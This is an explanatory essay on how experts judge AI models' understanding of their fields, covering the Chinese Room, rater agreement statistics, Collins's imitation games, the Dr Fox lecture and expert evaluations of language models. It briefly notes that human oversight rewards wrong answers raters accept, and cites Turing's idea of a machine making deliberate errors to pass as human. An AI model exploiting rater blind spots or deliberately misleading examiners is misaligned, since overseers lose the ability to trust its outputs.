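# How domain experts judge whether an AI model understands their field

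## What it means to judge understanding, and how such judgements are measured

A cardiologist asks a large language model, a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to write text, why beta blockers help people with heart failure. The benefit seems surprising because beta blockers slow the heart and weaken its beat, and these patients' hearts already pump too weakly. Its four-paragraph answer is that the body responds to a failing heart with a constant supply of stress hormones, which damage the heart muscle over months and years, and that the drug shields the muscle from these hormones. The answer is correct, but it reads like a good textbook, and the model's training text probably included many textbooks with the same explanation. The cardiologist must now decide whether the model understands why the drug works.

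Domain experts, people who do research or professional work in a field, often have to judge whether an AI model understands it. Companies that build language models pay them to rate answers, and use the ratings to train and check the models. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, opens with the point that whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning determines what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

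The cardiologist's verdict could rest on the answer's correctness, its fluency or the model's understanding, and a single mark out of five does not show which. An answer is correct if what it states is true, and fluent if it reads well, whether or not it is true. Understanding is the model's ability to apply an idea, explain it, connect it with other ideas and correct mistakes about it in new circumstances. To assess understanding, the cardiologist has to ask further questions, called probes, which an expert chooses to distinguish understanding from fluent imitation. One probe is whether a patient who arrived last night with fluid on the lungs should start the drug today. Usually the patient should not, because the heart depends on the stress hormones for the moment. Doctors wait until the patient is stable and begin with a small dose. The cardiologist could also ask why drugs that strengthen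 the heartbeat do not help these patients live longer, or what to tell a colleague who expects the benefit within hours.

A model can give a correct answer without understanding the problem. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes an experiment with puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids changing, then apply it to a new grid. Mitchell's group asked OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, all since superseded, to state the rule in words as well as produce the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or relied on some feature that the puzzle's designer had not intended. Marking only the grids would have missed this gap between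 models and people, though the gap is hard to interpret because a model may not have used the rule it stated to produce its grid.

### Three positions on understanding

Alan Turing thought that questioning could settle whether a machine thinks, or settle it as well as anything can. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with it, could not tell it from a person. He compared a simpler version of this game with the viva voce, an oral examination used to discover whether a candidate "really understands something" or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample examination, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests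 "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison with Christmas. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each question alters one thing about the line, so a candidate who had only memorised the poem and a commentary on it would soon run out of prepared replies. Turing argued that anyone who demands more than sustained success of this sort will end up doubting whether other people think.

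In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle denied that answering questions correctly shows that a program understands. He was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying for a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that nobody can distinguish from a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same program understands no more than he does.

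Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would still understand nothing. Critics also objected that people judge one another by behaviour too. He replied that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Few found the exchange conclusive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

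The most useful part of Searle's paper for people who rate answers is his concession that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person over a wide range of situations and we knew nothing more about it. He thinks the inference fails once we know that a program produces the behaviour. The cardiologist already knows this, but it is equally true of every language model and every answer, so knowing it does not help distinguish a model that will mislead a junior doctor from one that will not.

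Recent philosophy of science keeps Turing's method of testing by questions but does not require the machine to pass for a human. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which de Regt co-wrote, builds a graded test on this idea. On its account, an agent understands a phenomenon to the degree that it has sufficiently complete information about it, can give explanations that are consistent and fit the evidence, and can infer correctly how things would differ if circumstances did. Each ability has its own kind of question. "What is the charge of the electron?" requires only retrieval, while "Why is charge conserved?" requires an explanation. The most demanding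 questions require inferring what would happen in a changed situation, such as "What happens to the period of a weight bobbing on a spring if the spring is stiffer?" or "What happens if the spring breaks?"

Barman and colleagues defend relying on behaviour on the grounds that everyone already does. Teachers judge students' understanding by examination rather than by inspecting their brains, and it is unclear why understanding could not arise from a mechanism other than a brain. A follower of Searle will object that this replaces the question of what understanding is with the question of how much of it an agent can demonstrate, and in a sense it does. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge practical gaps in the proposal. Nobody has agreed on a threshold for enough understanding, and for some questions no expert is available or no answer is known.

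They also identified a way that an earlier proposal could mislead human judges. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) suggested that a machine should teach a theory to a student, and a referee should then question both. The machine would count as understanding the theory if the referee could not tell the quality of their explanations apart. But the referee would also struggle to tell them apart if the machine and the student were wrong in the same way.

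### What an expert rater can see

Whichever position is right, an expert rater sees only a model's behaviour. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that Turing's choice to test behaviour has for seven decades narrowed what AI researchers accept as evidence of intelligence. Developers can respond by examining a model's internal workings, but a specialist who can only exchange text with the model cannot.

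How much a model's behaviour reveals about its understanding depends on the question it is asked. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far a dropped object falls in a given time. One looks up the distance in a table of past measurements. The other calculates it from Newton's laws, as half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time. On some test the table scores 83% and the equation 76%, because the equation ignores air resistance. A rater who goes by the score will prefer the table. But if the rater asks about a time that is missing from the table, only the equation can give an answer. This question separates the two programs because the rater knows what is in the table. Raters usually don't know what is in the training text of a model trained on much of the internet, and a question that seems new to a specialist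 may have a dozen published answers.

Raters can credit a model with more understanding than its performance supports (over-attribution) or with less (under-attribution). Because both errors are defined by performance, followers of Turing and of Searle can agree that a rater has made one of them while disagreeing about whether machines understand anything. According to Chen and colleagues, over-attribution can arise when a model performs better than its real ability, as when it does well on a familiar test but poorly on a slight variation of it. Under-attribution can arise when a model has an ability that its performance doesn't show but that would appear under other conditions.

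Some researchers think that crediting AI models with too little understanding is now a more common mistake than crediting them with too much. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from models' behaviour that it does. In a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, their lowest level of evidence includes ordinary conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and leading models already meet both. They add, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that people receive credit for general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". That is true, because a person who explains beta blockers well has almost always learned related material too, so an examiner can safely infer a great deal from a short answer.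 An examiner has to find out whether the same inference holds for a language model.

### Checking the rater

Researchers who study expert judgement use methods such as blind grading and rubrics to keep fluency and prejudice from affecting the verdict. In blind grading, raters don't know who or what produced an answer, so their feelings about machines can't bias their scores unless the prose style reveals the author. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. For the patient with fluid on the lungs, one criterion might be that the answer advises waiting until the patient is stable. Rubrics help raters focus on content rather than prose, but they include only the criteria their writers thought of, and a memorised answer may meet them all.

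Neither device shows whether the rater is right. To determine that, a study needs a reference standard, meaning independent evidence of correctness to check the verdict against, such as the outcome of an experiment or a computer-verified proof. Researchers can then calculate the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater passes as right. If 40 answers in a batch are wrong and the rater passes 10 of them, the rate is 25%, however many right answers the batch contains. A rater who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so the rate means little without knowing how many right answers the rater rejected.

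### Agreement between raters

Many studies have no reference standard, because the questions are too new or too much a matter of judgement. They report inter-rater agreement instead, which is how often raters give the same item the same verdict. Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A accepts** | 60 | 15 |
| **Expert A rejects** | 15 | 10 |

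They agree on 70 answers, so raw agreement is 0.70, which sounds respectable. But each expert accepts 75 answers out of 100, and two people who accept three quarters of everything will often coincide without reading a word. By chance alone both would accept 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the answers and both would reject 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which makes a chance agreement of 0.625. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

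κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these two experts, at 0.20, are a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they had both accepted 35 answers, both rejected 35 and disagreed on the same 30, raw agreement would still be 0.70, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would double to 0.40. High raw agreement can therefore reflect little more than both experts' tendency to accept answers.

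Kappa can also be misleading, because it can be low even when experts agree on most answers. If two experts judge 100 answers, both accept 90, and each accepts five of the remaining 10 that the other rejects, they agree on 90% of the answers but their kappa is slightly below zero. When nearly every answer in a batch is good, a low kappa may be due more to the batch than to the experts.

Agreement between raters, even after correction for chance, does not show that they are right. Two experts who learned the same mistake from the same textbook could reach a kappa of 1. In the table above, kappa is 0.20 regardless of which answers are actually wrong. If only the 10 answers that both experts rejected are wrong, each expert has a false acceptance rate of zero. If 30 more are wrong, including 20 that both experts accepted and 10 that only one accepted (five each), then each expert has accepted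 25 of the 40 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 62.5%.

Mitchell describes a case in which experts agreed and were wrong. In 1904 a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. An official study found the ability genuine, and most biologists, psychologists and doctors were convinced. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop. Pfungst discovered this by changing the conditions of the test. More observers would not have exposed it, since they would have watched the same performance.

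Researchers can hide disagreement when they merge several raters' scores into one, usually by taking the median, and treat the result as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings that other researchers had used in this way to test language models as judges of software work. One set consisted of 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what a code change does and why. Six volunteers scored each message from 0 to 4. Their overall agreement was 0.57 on how well the message described the change and 0.69 on how well it gave the reason, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and graded scores. On messages where the six scores lay two or more points apart, agreement fell to 0.24 and 0.40. Some of that drop is built in, because these messages were selected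 for disagreement. The more informative finding is that they made up 45% of the set on one criterion and 50% on the other, which a reader would not have guessed from the overall agreement.

Comparing a model with the median human score can also make it look like a better judge than it is, because a median of six scores is a steadier target than any one person's score. On the disputed messages, GPT-4's scores for how well the reason came across agreed with the human median at 0.63, while the humans agreed with one another at only 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, the volunteers reached 0.57, and the model's remaining lead was too small to distinguish from noise. Three much newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better judges than GPT-4. Disagreement between people doesn't necessarily mean that anyone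 was careless. When the criterion is partly a matter of taste or, as with doctors who disagree about the best advice, of professional judgement, there may be no single right score for the median to approximate.

These judgements matter to AI developers particularly because of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided, such as a very long proof or a large body of code. One model may criticise another's answer, two models may argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a model may break a task into pieces small enough for a person to inspect. Each of these methods relies at some point on a human verdict. Researchers often test the methods by having non-experts use them and comparing the results with domain experts' verdicts, so a mistake the experts share counts as a success. Training on human approval has the same weakness, since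 a wrong answer that raters accept earns the same reward as a right one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues more generally that until people can confirm independently that AI systems are reliable and pursue the aims their developers intended, the check on them "needs humans who understand". The paper counts the ability to challenge a claim, and reject it when necessary, as part of understanding. A rater's false acceptance rate is one measure of how often that ability fails.

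## Physicists and philosophers try to tell a colleague from an imitator

The sociologist Harry Collins has twice taken a written test in gravitational-wave physics, a subject in which he has no degree, to see whether physicists could tell his answers from a colleague's. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as the collision of two dead stars. Physicists detect them with lasers that measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors kilometres apart. Collins began interviewing these physicists in 1972 and went to nearly every conference they held from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Collins (2017), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls talking physics with them over coffee and meals and doing it rather well, although he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

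He calls what he had acquired interactional expertise. Someone who has it has learned the specialists' language, by talking with the people who do the work, well enough to make sound technical judgements. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to the field, and a physicist who designs a better mirror has both kinds.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) trace the idea of interactional expertise to an argument about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth and yet spoke fluently. Collins concluded that one person can come to understand a practice through conversation alone, as long as others in the community keep the practice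 going. He and Evans later made the bold conjecture that someone with interactional expertise can in principle do as well as a full practitioner in any test that uses only language. They concede that Sacks's account of Madeleine is weak evidence, since he wrote it for another purpose. They also looked for the conjecture's limits by testing blind people who posed as sighted, and were surprised when it held. Blind people were much better at posing as sighted than sighted people were at posing as blind, which makes sense because blind people spend their lives among sighted people's talk and the reverse is seldom true.

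### Seven questions and nine judges

In Collins's first test, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine other physicists from the field then read both sets of answers without names and had to say which set was Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two mistook Collins for the physicist.

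*Nature* headlined its story "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins thought that readers could take this to mean a hoax, and he insisted that he had demonstrated genuine understanding. How far the result supports him depends on the questions, and the rules barred mathematical ones. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of the 2007 book in which Collins and Evans set out their theory, points out that a single mathematical problem would surely have given Collins away. Collins and Evans argue in the book that physicists do not calculate while they talk in meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many of them do not need mathematics at all. The reviewer found this so unlikely that they asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about it, who replied that mathematics was central to his work.

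The ban on mathematics ruled out the questions most likely to expose Collins, a sociologist. Such questions would do little to expose a leading language model, which can solve olympiad problems.

The test was also small, comparing only one sociologist with one physicist. A judge who said "I can't tell" may have thought both sets of answers were excellent, or that both had too little detail to judge.

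### Eight questions and a mark out of 32

By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. Sathyaprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff University who had helped with the earlier test, wrote eight new questions. Several were about what would follow if something changed, the type of question that Barman and colleagues rank as the most demanding. One was how the detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if an experimentalist made the laser ten times more powerful. Another was what physicists should conclude if five years of observations included a supernova in our galaxy and 200 gamma-ray bursts but no gravitational-wave signal.

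The nine people who answered were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. The markers received the 72 answers in random order, so they couldn't follow one person's answers through the set. They gave an answer 4 points if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the writer seemed to understand it, 2 if the writer was unconvincing, and 1 if the writer seemed not to know the subject. Each person's eight answers could therefore total from 8 to 32 points.

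Collins used this scale to measure how well each writer knew the physics, whereas the nine judges in the first test had to say who wrote what. The table gives the average totals. Two physicists from other fields, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, marked the answers some time after the other markers.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 physicists from other fields | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
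|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 18 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists in the first column scored Collins two points below their own colleagues and six points above the astronomers. The astronomers averaged 2.4 points a question, not far above "unconvincing". They did know something about the subject. The one who did best had drawn on years of seminars by gravitational-wave physicists, papers read for review committees and popular science articles. Specialists could still tell this knowledge from the kind that comes from daily contact with the field.

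Markers further from the specialty saw less of this difference. When the specialists marked, the gap between their colleagues and the astronomers was eight points. It was four points for the two outside physicists and for the social scientists who knew Collins's work, and only two for the ordinary social scientists. The ordinary social scientists gave everyone between 17 and 20 and ranked Collins first. Collins takes their marks to show how easily the public can be fooled, because all experts look the same to people outside the field.

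The outside physicists' average combines two markers who scored very differently. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19, which is close to marking at random. The first is the only marker or group of markers in the test to set Collins well apart from the specialists. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects that writing style played a part. The Physics World reviewer's argument suggests another possible explanation. The reviewer held that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist with interactional expertise, because experience of doing physics carries over. Two markers who disagree this much cannot settle the matter, but their disagreement is a reason not to assume that a scientist can judge a neighbouring field.

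These figures come from a handful of people, and Collins designed the test, took it and helped to mark it. The gap between 27 and 19 is probably large enough to be meaningful despite this, but the gap between 27 and 25 may not be.

### An answer that was right ten years earlier

Collins gave his own answers a score of 28 and the physicists' answers 23. He marked them four months after writing his own and recognised only two as his, but he may still have favoured his answers because people tend to agree with what they would have said. When he reviewed the physicists' answers he had marked down, he found that he had graded one carelessly and had not understood two others.

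Collins's most instructive mistake was about the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector that physicists would build underground and keep extremely cold. The question was which sources of noise this would reduce. Collins thought the main reason for going underground was to escape gravity gradients, small changes in the gravitational pull on the mirrors. Wind causes these changes by altering the density of the air near a detector, and a shallow tunnel is enough to escape this effect. The physicists answered differently, and Collins was sure they were wrong. After many inquiries, he learned that his answer had been correct a decade earlier. Physicists had since found that the effect of the air was small, and that the serious changes in pull came from tiny ripples that seismic noise sends across the surface of the ground. Escaping those takes a much deeper tunnel, and there are other ways to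 compensate for them.

Collins knew a great deal about the subject, but he made an error of under-attribution when he marked down people who understood it better than he did, because their answers contradicted something he had learned from people like them. A retired specialist rating a language model's answers could easily do the same, and neither the rater nor the developer would notice unless someone made inquiries as Collins did. The opposite error can also occur when a model repeats claims that were true when its training text was written but no longer are, and a rater who has also been away from the field accepts them.

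Collins thinks he could have filled the gaps in his technical knowledge with a few emails. He was more worried about losing domain-specific discrimination, his term for the knowledge about people in their field that specialists use to decide whose claims to take seriously. His example is Joe Weber, a physicist whose claims to have detected gravitational waves were controversial in the 1970s. In 1996 Weber published a paper that linked his old signals to gamma-ray bursts. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it, because Weber had so little credibility left that the others saw no need to. To an outsider, though, the paper looks as if it might deserve a Nobel prize, and in 2015 the automatic screening at the main online archive for physics papers let it through.

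Blind grading keeps experts from acting on their prejudices, but also from using this knowledge. That is usually a fair trade, though an expert reading an unsigned answer has less information than they would at a conference. Raters of language models are in a similar position even when they know which model wrote an answer. They can infer something from the name about how reliable the model tends to be, but little about the particular claim they are judging.

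### The actor who lectured on game theory

The ordinary social scientists in Collins's test could not rank the answers, but nobody impressed them much. A good performer can impress an audience that does not know the subject far more. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment in which an actor named Michael Fox, posing as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, lectured on mathematical game theory in medical education. According to the magazine *Significance*, the talk took phrases from a *Scientific American* article on game theory, stripped them of their meaning, and mixed them with allusions to unrelated subjects. Knight writes in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that the script was full of contradictions and errors of logic, that the question time was just as contrived, and that Fox delivered it all with humour and a warm smile.

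The 55 people who heard the lecture, in three audiences, included psychiatrists, psychologists, and educators and administrators taking a graduate course. In each audience, favourable responses outnumbered unfavourable ones, and nobody recognised the lecture as nonsense.

The questionnaire doesn't show that professionals will believe anything a confident speaker tells them, although writers often cite the lecture as proof of this. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, its items included whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way. A listener could honestly answer yes to all of those after an hour of nonsense. No item covered whether the listener had understood the talk, and some of the written comments suggest that people had not. One listener called it "too intellectual",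 and another thought that Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together.

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, a 2014 replication, Peer and Babad added a question of this kind. They showed the original video to new groups of students, and every group again rated the lecture highly. The students enjoyed it but, when asked, said they did not believe they had learned anything from it.

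An AI developer who asks raters whether an answer is clear, engaging and well organised is using something close to the 1973 questionnaire, and will learn how fluent the answer is. Asking raters what they learned, or whether they could follow the argument, should help, but a listener who admits to having learned nothing has still not noticed that the lecture was empty. To notice that, Fox's audiences would have needed some game theory and a question he could not deflect, since his answers to the questions they did ask satisfied them.

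### Four machine answers and one by Daniel Dennett

Philosophers have taken a test much like Collins's first, with a language model as the imitator. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model now several generations old, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his writing on consciousness and free will. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best ones. Judges saw the five answers together and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

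Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked his answer over the machine's 51% of the time, while the experimenters had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%. A third group, with no special knowledge of philosophy, had five questions each and only had to say which answer came from a human philosopher. They got 1.20 right on average, compared with 1 expected from guessing.

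These percentages overstate the judges' ability a little because they include lucky guesses, just as raw agreement between two raters includes agreement by chance. If a judge who fails to recognise Dennett guesses at random among the five answers, a score of 51% means that the judge recognised him on (0.51 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 39%, of the questions. The same calculation gives 35% for the blog readers and 5% for the ordinary participants.

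As in Collins's test, people with no background in the subject could barely tell the answers apart, but this time the closest specialists had almost no advantage over people somewhat further from the subject. One likely reason is that philosophers publish their views in full, so anybody who reads philosophy blogs may have come across a good deal of Dennett. Gravitational-wave physicists pass on much of what they know in conversations that even astronomers working nearby don't hear.

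*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* warns that its experiment was not a Turing test, because the judges saw only five finished answers to each question and could not question the model. The results therefore don't show that GPT-3 had half-mastered Dennett's philosophy. Turing's examiner learned much more from the candidate's next three replies about the sonnet than from the first. A Dennett scholar able to ask follow-up questions could have asked the model to defend its answer against a well-known critic, or to reconcile it with its answer to the previous question.

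The judges were also deciding who wrote each answer, and they could get that right without considering whether the answer was any good. An answer might be sound philosophy that Dennett would never have written, or a string of his favourite phrases with no argument.

### Who can recognise a machine's writing

Specialists have done poorly when asked directly whether a person or a machine wrote a text in their field. For *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, Casal and Kessler (2023) recruited 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of leading journals in applied linguistics. Each read four research abstracts from a pool of eight. Half of the pool came from papers published in 2021 or 2022, and GPT-4 wrote the other half from summaries of the same papers. The reviewers identified the author correctly 38.9% of the time. Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong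 answer, so comparing this figure with the 50% expected from guessing makes the reviewers look somewhat worse than they were. None of the 72 got all four right, and they did worse on the machine's abstracts (33.7%) than on the human ones (44.1%).

Seven of the reviewers explained their choices in interviews. They mostly attributed an abstract's strengths, such as coherence or precise detail, to people and its weaknesses to the machine. Reviewers who went by coherence were right in two cases out of nine. One thought an abstract written by GPT-4 had an author's distinctive style. The numbers are tiny, but the reasoning explains the poor results. The reviewers inferred who had written an abstract from how good the writing was, and by 2023 that no longer worked.

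University examiners have also failed to spot machine-written work. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to exams in five psychology modules at a British university under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average graded them about half a classification boundary higher than real students' work.

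People who often write with language models are much better at recognising AI-written text than people who rarely do. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether 300 magazine and newspaper articles were written by humans or AI. Half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, all since replaced by their makers. In the first batch of 60, four people who seldom or never wrote with such models identified 57% of the AI articles but mislabelled about 52% of the human ones. This is close to guessing, though they felt confident. Five people who often wrote or edited with the models identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled fewer than 5% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

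The first of the five had stood out in a pilot, and Russell and colleagues then looked for four more like that person, so the group was not a random sample of frequent users. The five also differed in skill, and one missed every article that o1-pro had written under instructions to sound human. But together they had learned to spot habits that the linguists did not know to look for. Models overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" and tended to end on a vaguely hopeful note. Human journalists kept writing "says" where a model would vary it with "notes" or "explains".

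Russell and colleagues chose articles that require no specialist knowledge, and none of these habits shows whether an article is true. A correct proof can have "crucial" in every paragraph, and a model that learned to write "says" would be harder to detect but would understand no more. A machine can also be detected because it is too accurate. Turing expected an interrogator to try arithmetic, and suggested that the machine make deliberate mistakes to avoid being identified. An interrogator who marked the machine down for failing to pass as human could otherwise be penalizing it for correct arithmetic.

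Failing to spot a machine is just as uninformative. These judges could not find a difference in these answers, but the ordinary social scientists in Collins's test could hardly tell a gravitational-wave physicist from a sociologist. A judge needs to have read a lot of machine writing to recognise a machine, but needs knowledge of gravity gradients, preferably from this year, and the chance to ask a follow-up question to judge whether the machine understands them. One person may have both kinds of experience, but having one is not evidence of having the other.

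The two tasks affect each other in blind grading, which works only if raters cannot recognise the machine's prose. Casal and Kessler's linguists probably could not, but specialists who now use language models for their own writing every day may recognise it within two sentences. Researchers can check for this by asking raters to guess whether a person or a model wrote each answer, then testing whether the scores correlate with the guesses.

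### Whether a machine can learn a field by reading

Collins's views from the 1990s give a reason to doubt that a language model could have interactional expertise, even though learning mostly from text makes it seem a strong candidate. He agreed with Lenat that an intelligent being could manage without a normal human body. But, as Collins and Evans recount, he held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, meaning that they could not grow into a community by taking part in its talk. On his and Evans's scale, somebody who has read the original research papers ranks above somebody who has read popular books, but below anybody who has absorbed what the researchers never write down. For example, somebody who knew the field only from its journals would have had no reason to skip Weber's 1996 paper.

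Collins returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024). He called the improvement in how machines handle language startling, and accepted that learning from the internet might let them keep up with changes in human knowledge. But he denied that this amounted to socialisation. He argued that language models have had nothing like the upbringing that gives people their moral understanding, and that they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. Developers try to make up for the missing upbringing afterwards by having people bring the models into line with accepted values. Collins allowed that later models, with a better grasp of speech and of physical objects, might acquire something equivalent to a childhood.

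This position is in tension with his own tests. Collins and Evans say that understanding a practice, as opposed to being able to carry it out, should be tested by conversation or by question and answer. By that definition, if four gravitational-wave physicists marked a model's answers at 25, the model would understand their subject about as well as Collins did, however it had learned. His point about upbringing would then have to be a prediction that further questions would reveal something the model had missed, as the question about the Einstein Telescope revealed the ten years that Collins had missed.

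## Superconductivity researchers question models about an unsolved problem

Physicists who study high-temperature superconductors have tested how well AI systems can learn a field from its papers. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is cold enough. In 1986 researchers discovered that cuprates, a group of ceramics containing copper and oxygen, superconduct at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. Even the best cuprate must be cooled to about −140°C. Physicists still do not agree on why cuprates superconduct.

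Cuprates suit such a test because a newcomer cannot absorb the thousands of papers on them, but specialists can still list most of the ones that matter. Competing theories explain the same measurements, and researchers have revised or dropped some early claims. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues point out in *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (2026) that sometimes only people with long experience of a field know why researchers abandoned an idea that looked promising.

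Peskoff and Stewart had already run a small test of this kind across many fields. In *Credible without Credit* (2023), 10 experts in science and culture assessed two language models on 100 expert-written questions. The answers were consistently coherent and concise, but their accuracy was mixed.

### Six systems and nine graders

For the cuprate study, 12 experts wrote 67 questions and recommended 15 review articles. The team collected the papers those articles cited, added 28 recent experimental papers, and used a language model to separate experiments from theory. This left a library of 1,726 experimental papers.

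Four of the six systems searched the web: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two answered from the library. One was NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents a user supplies. The team built the other, which retrieved relevant passages and figures from the library and used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write an answer from the passages.

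The team collected the answers in December 2024 and hid the systems' names. Nine experts then each graded the answers to some of the questions, giving 0 for bad, 1 for OK and 2 for good on each of four criteria. The criteria were balance (mentioning other views where the field disagreed), completeness (leaving out no known experimental facts), brevity, and evidence (relying on trustworthy experiments and citing them).

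NotebookLM had the highest average scores for balance, completeness and evidence. The table gives p-values for the comparison between its scores and those of each other system. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two systems were equally good, so a small one means the gap is unlikely to be due to luck.

| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Completeness | Brevity | Evidence |
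|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.011 | under 0.001 |
| Gemini | under 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.25 | under 0.001 |

The team's two descriptions of the brevity scores conflict. Guo and colleagues put NotebookLM slightly ahead, but in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, two of them, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), call it the least succinct. The second description fits NotebookLM's answers better. When asked for a concise answer to one question, it gave three perspectives and an analysis of how they were related before a section headed "Concise Answer to the Query".

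Guo and colleagues conclude that systems confined to a curated library did better than systems that searched the web. That is true of NotebookLM, but the custom system used the same library and did not clearly beat any of the web systems on completeness. The p-values imply that it scored below ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini on evidence. They blame its simple method of searching the text. Gemini, which searched the web, was among the top three for both balance and completeness.

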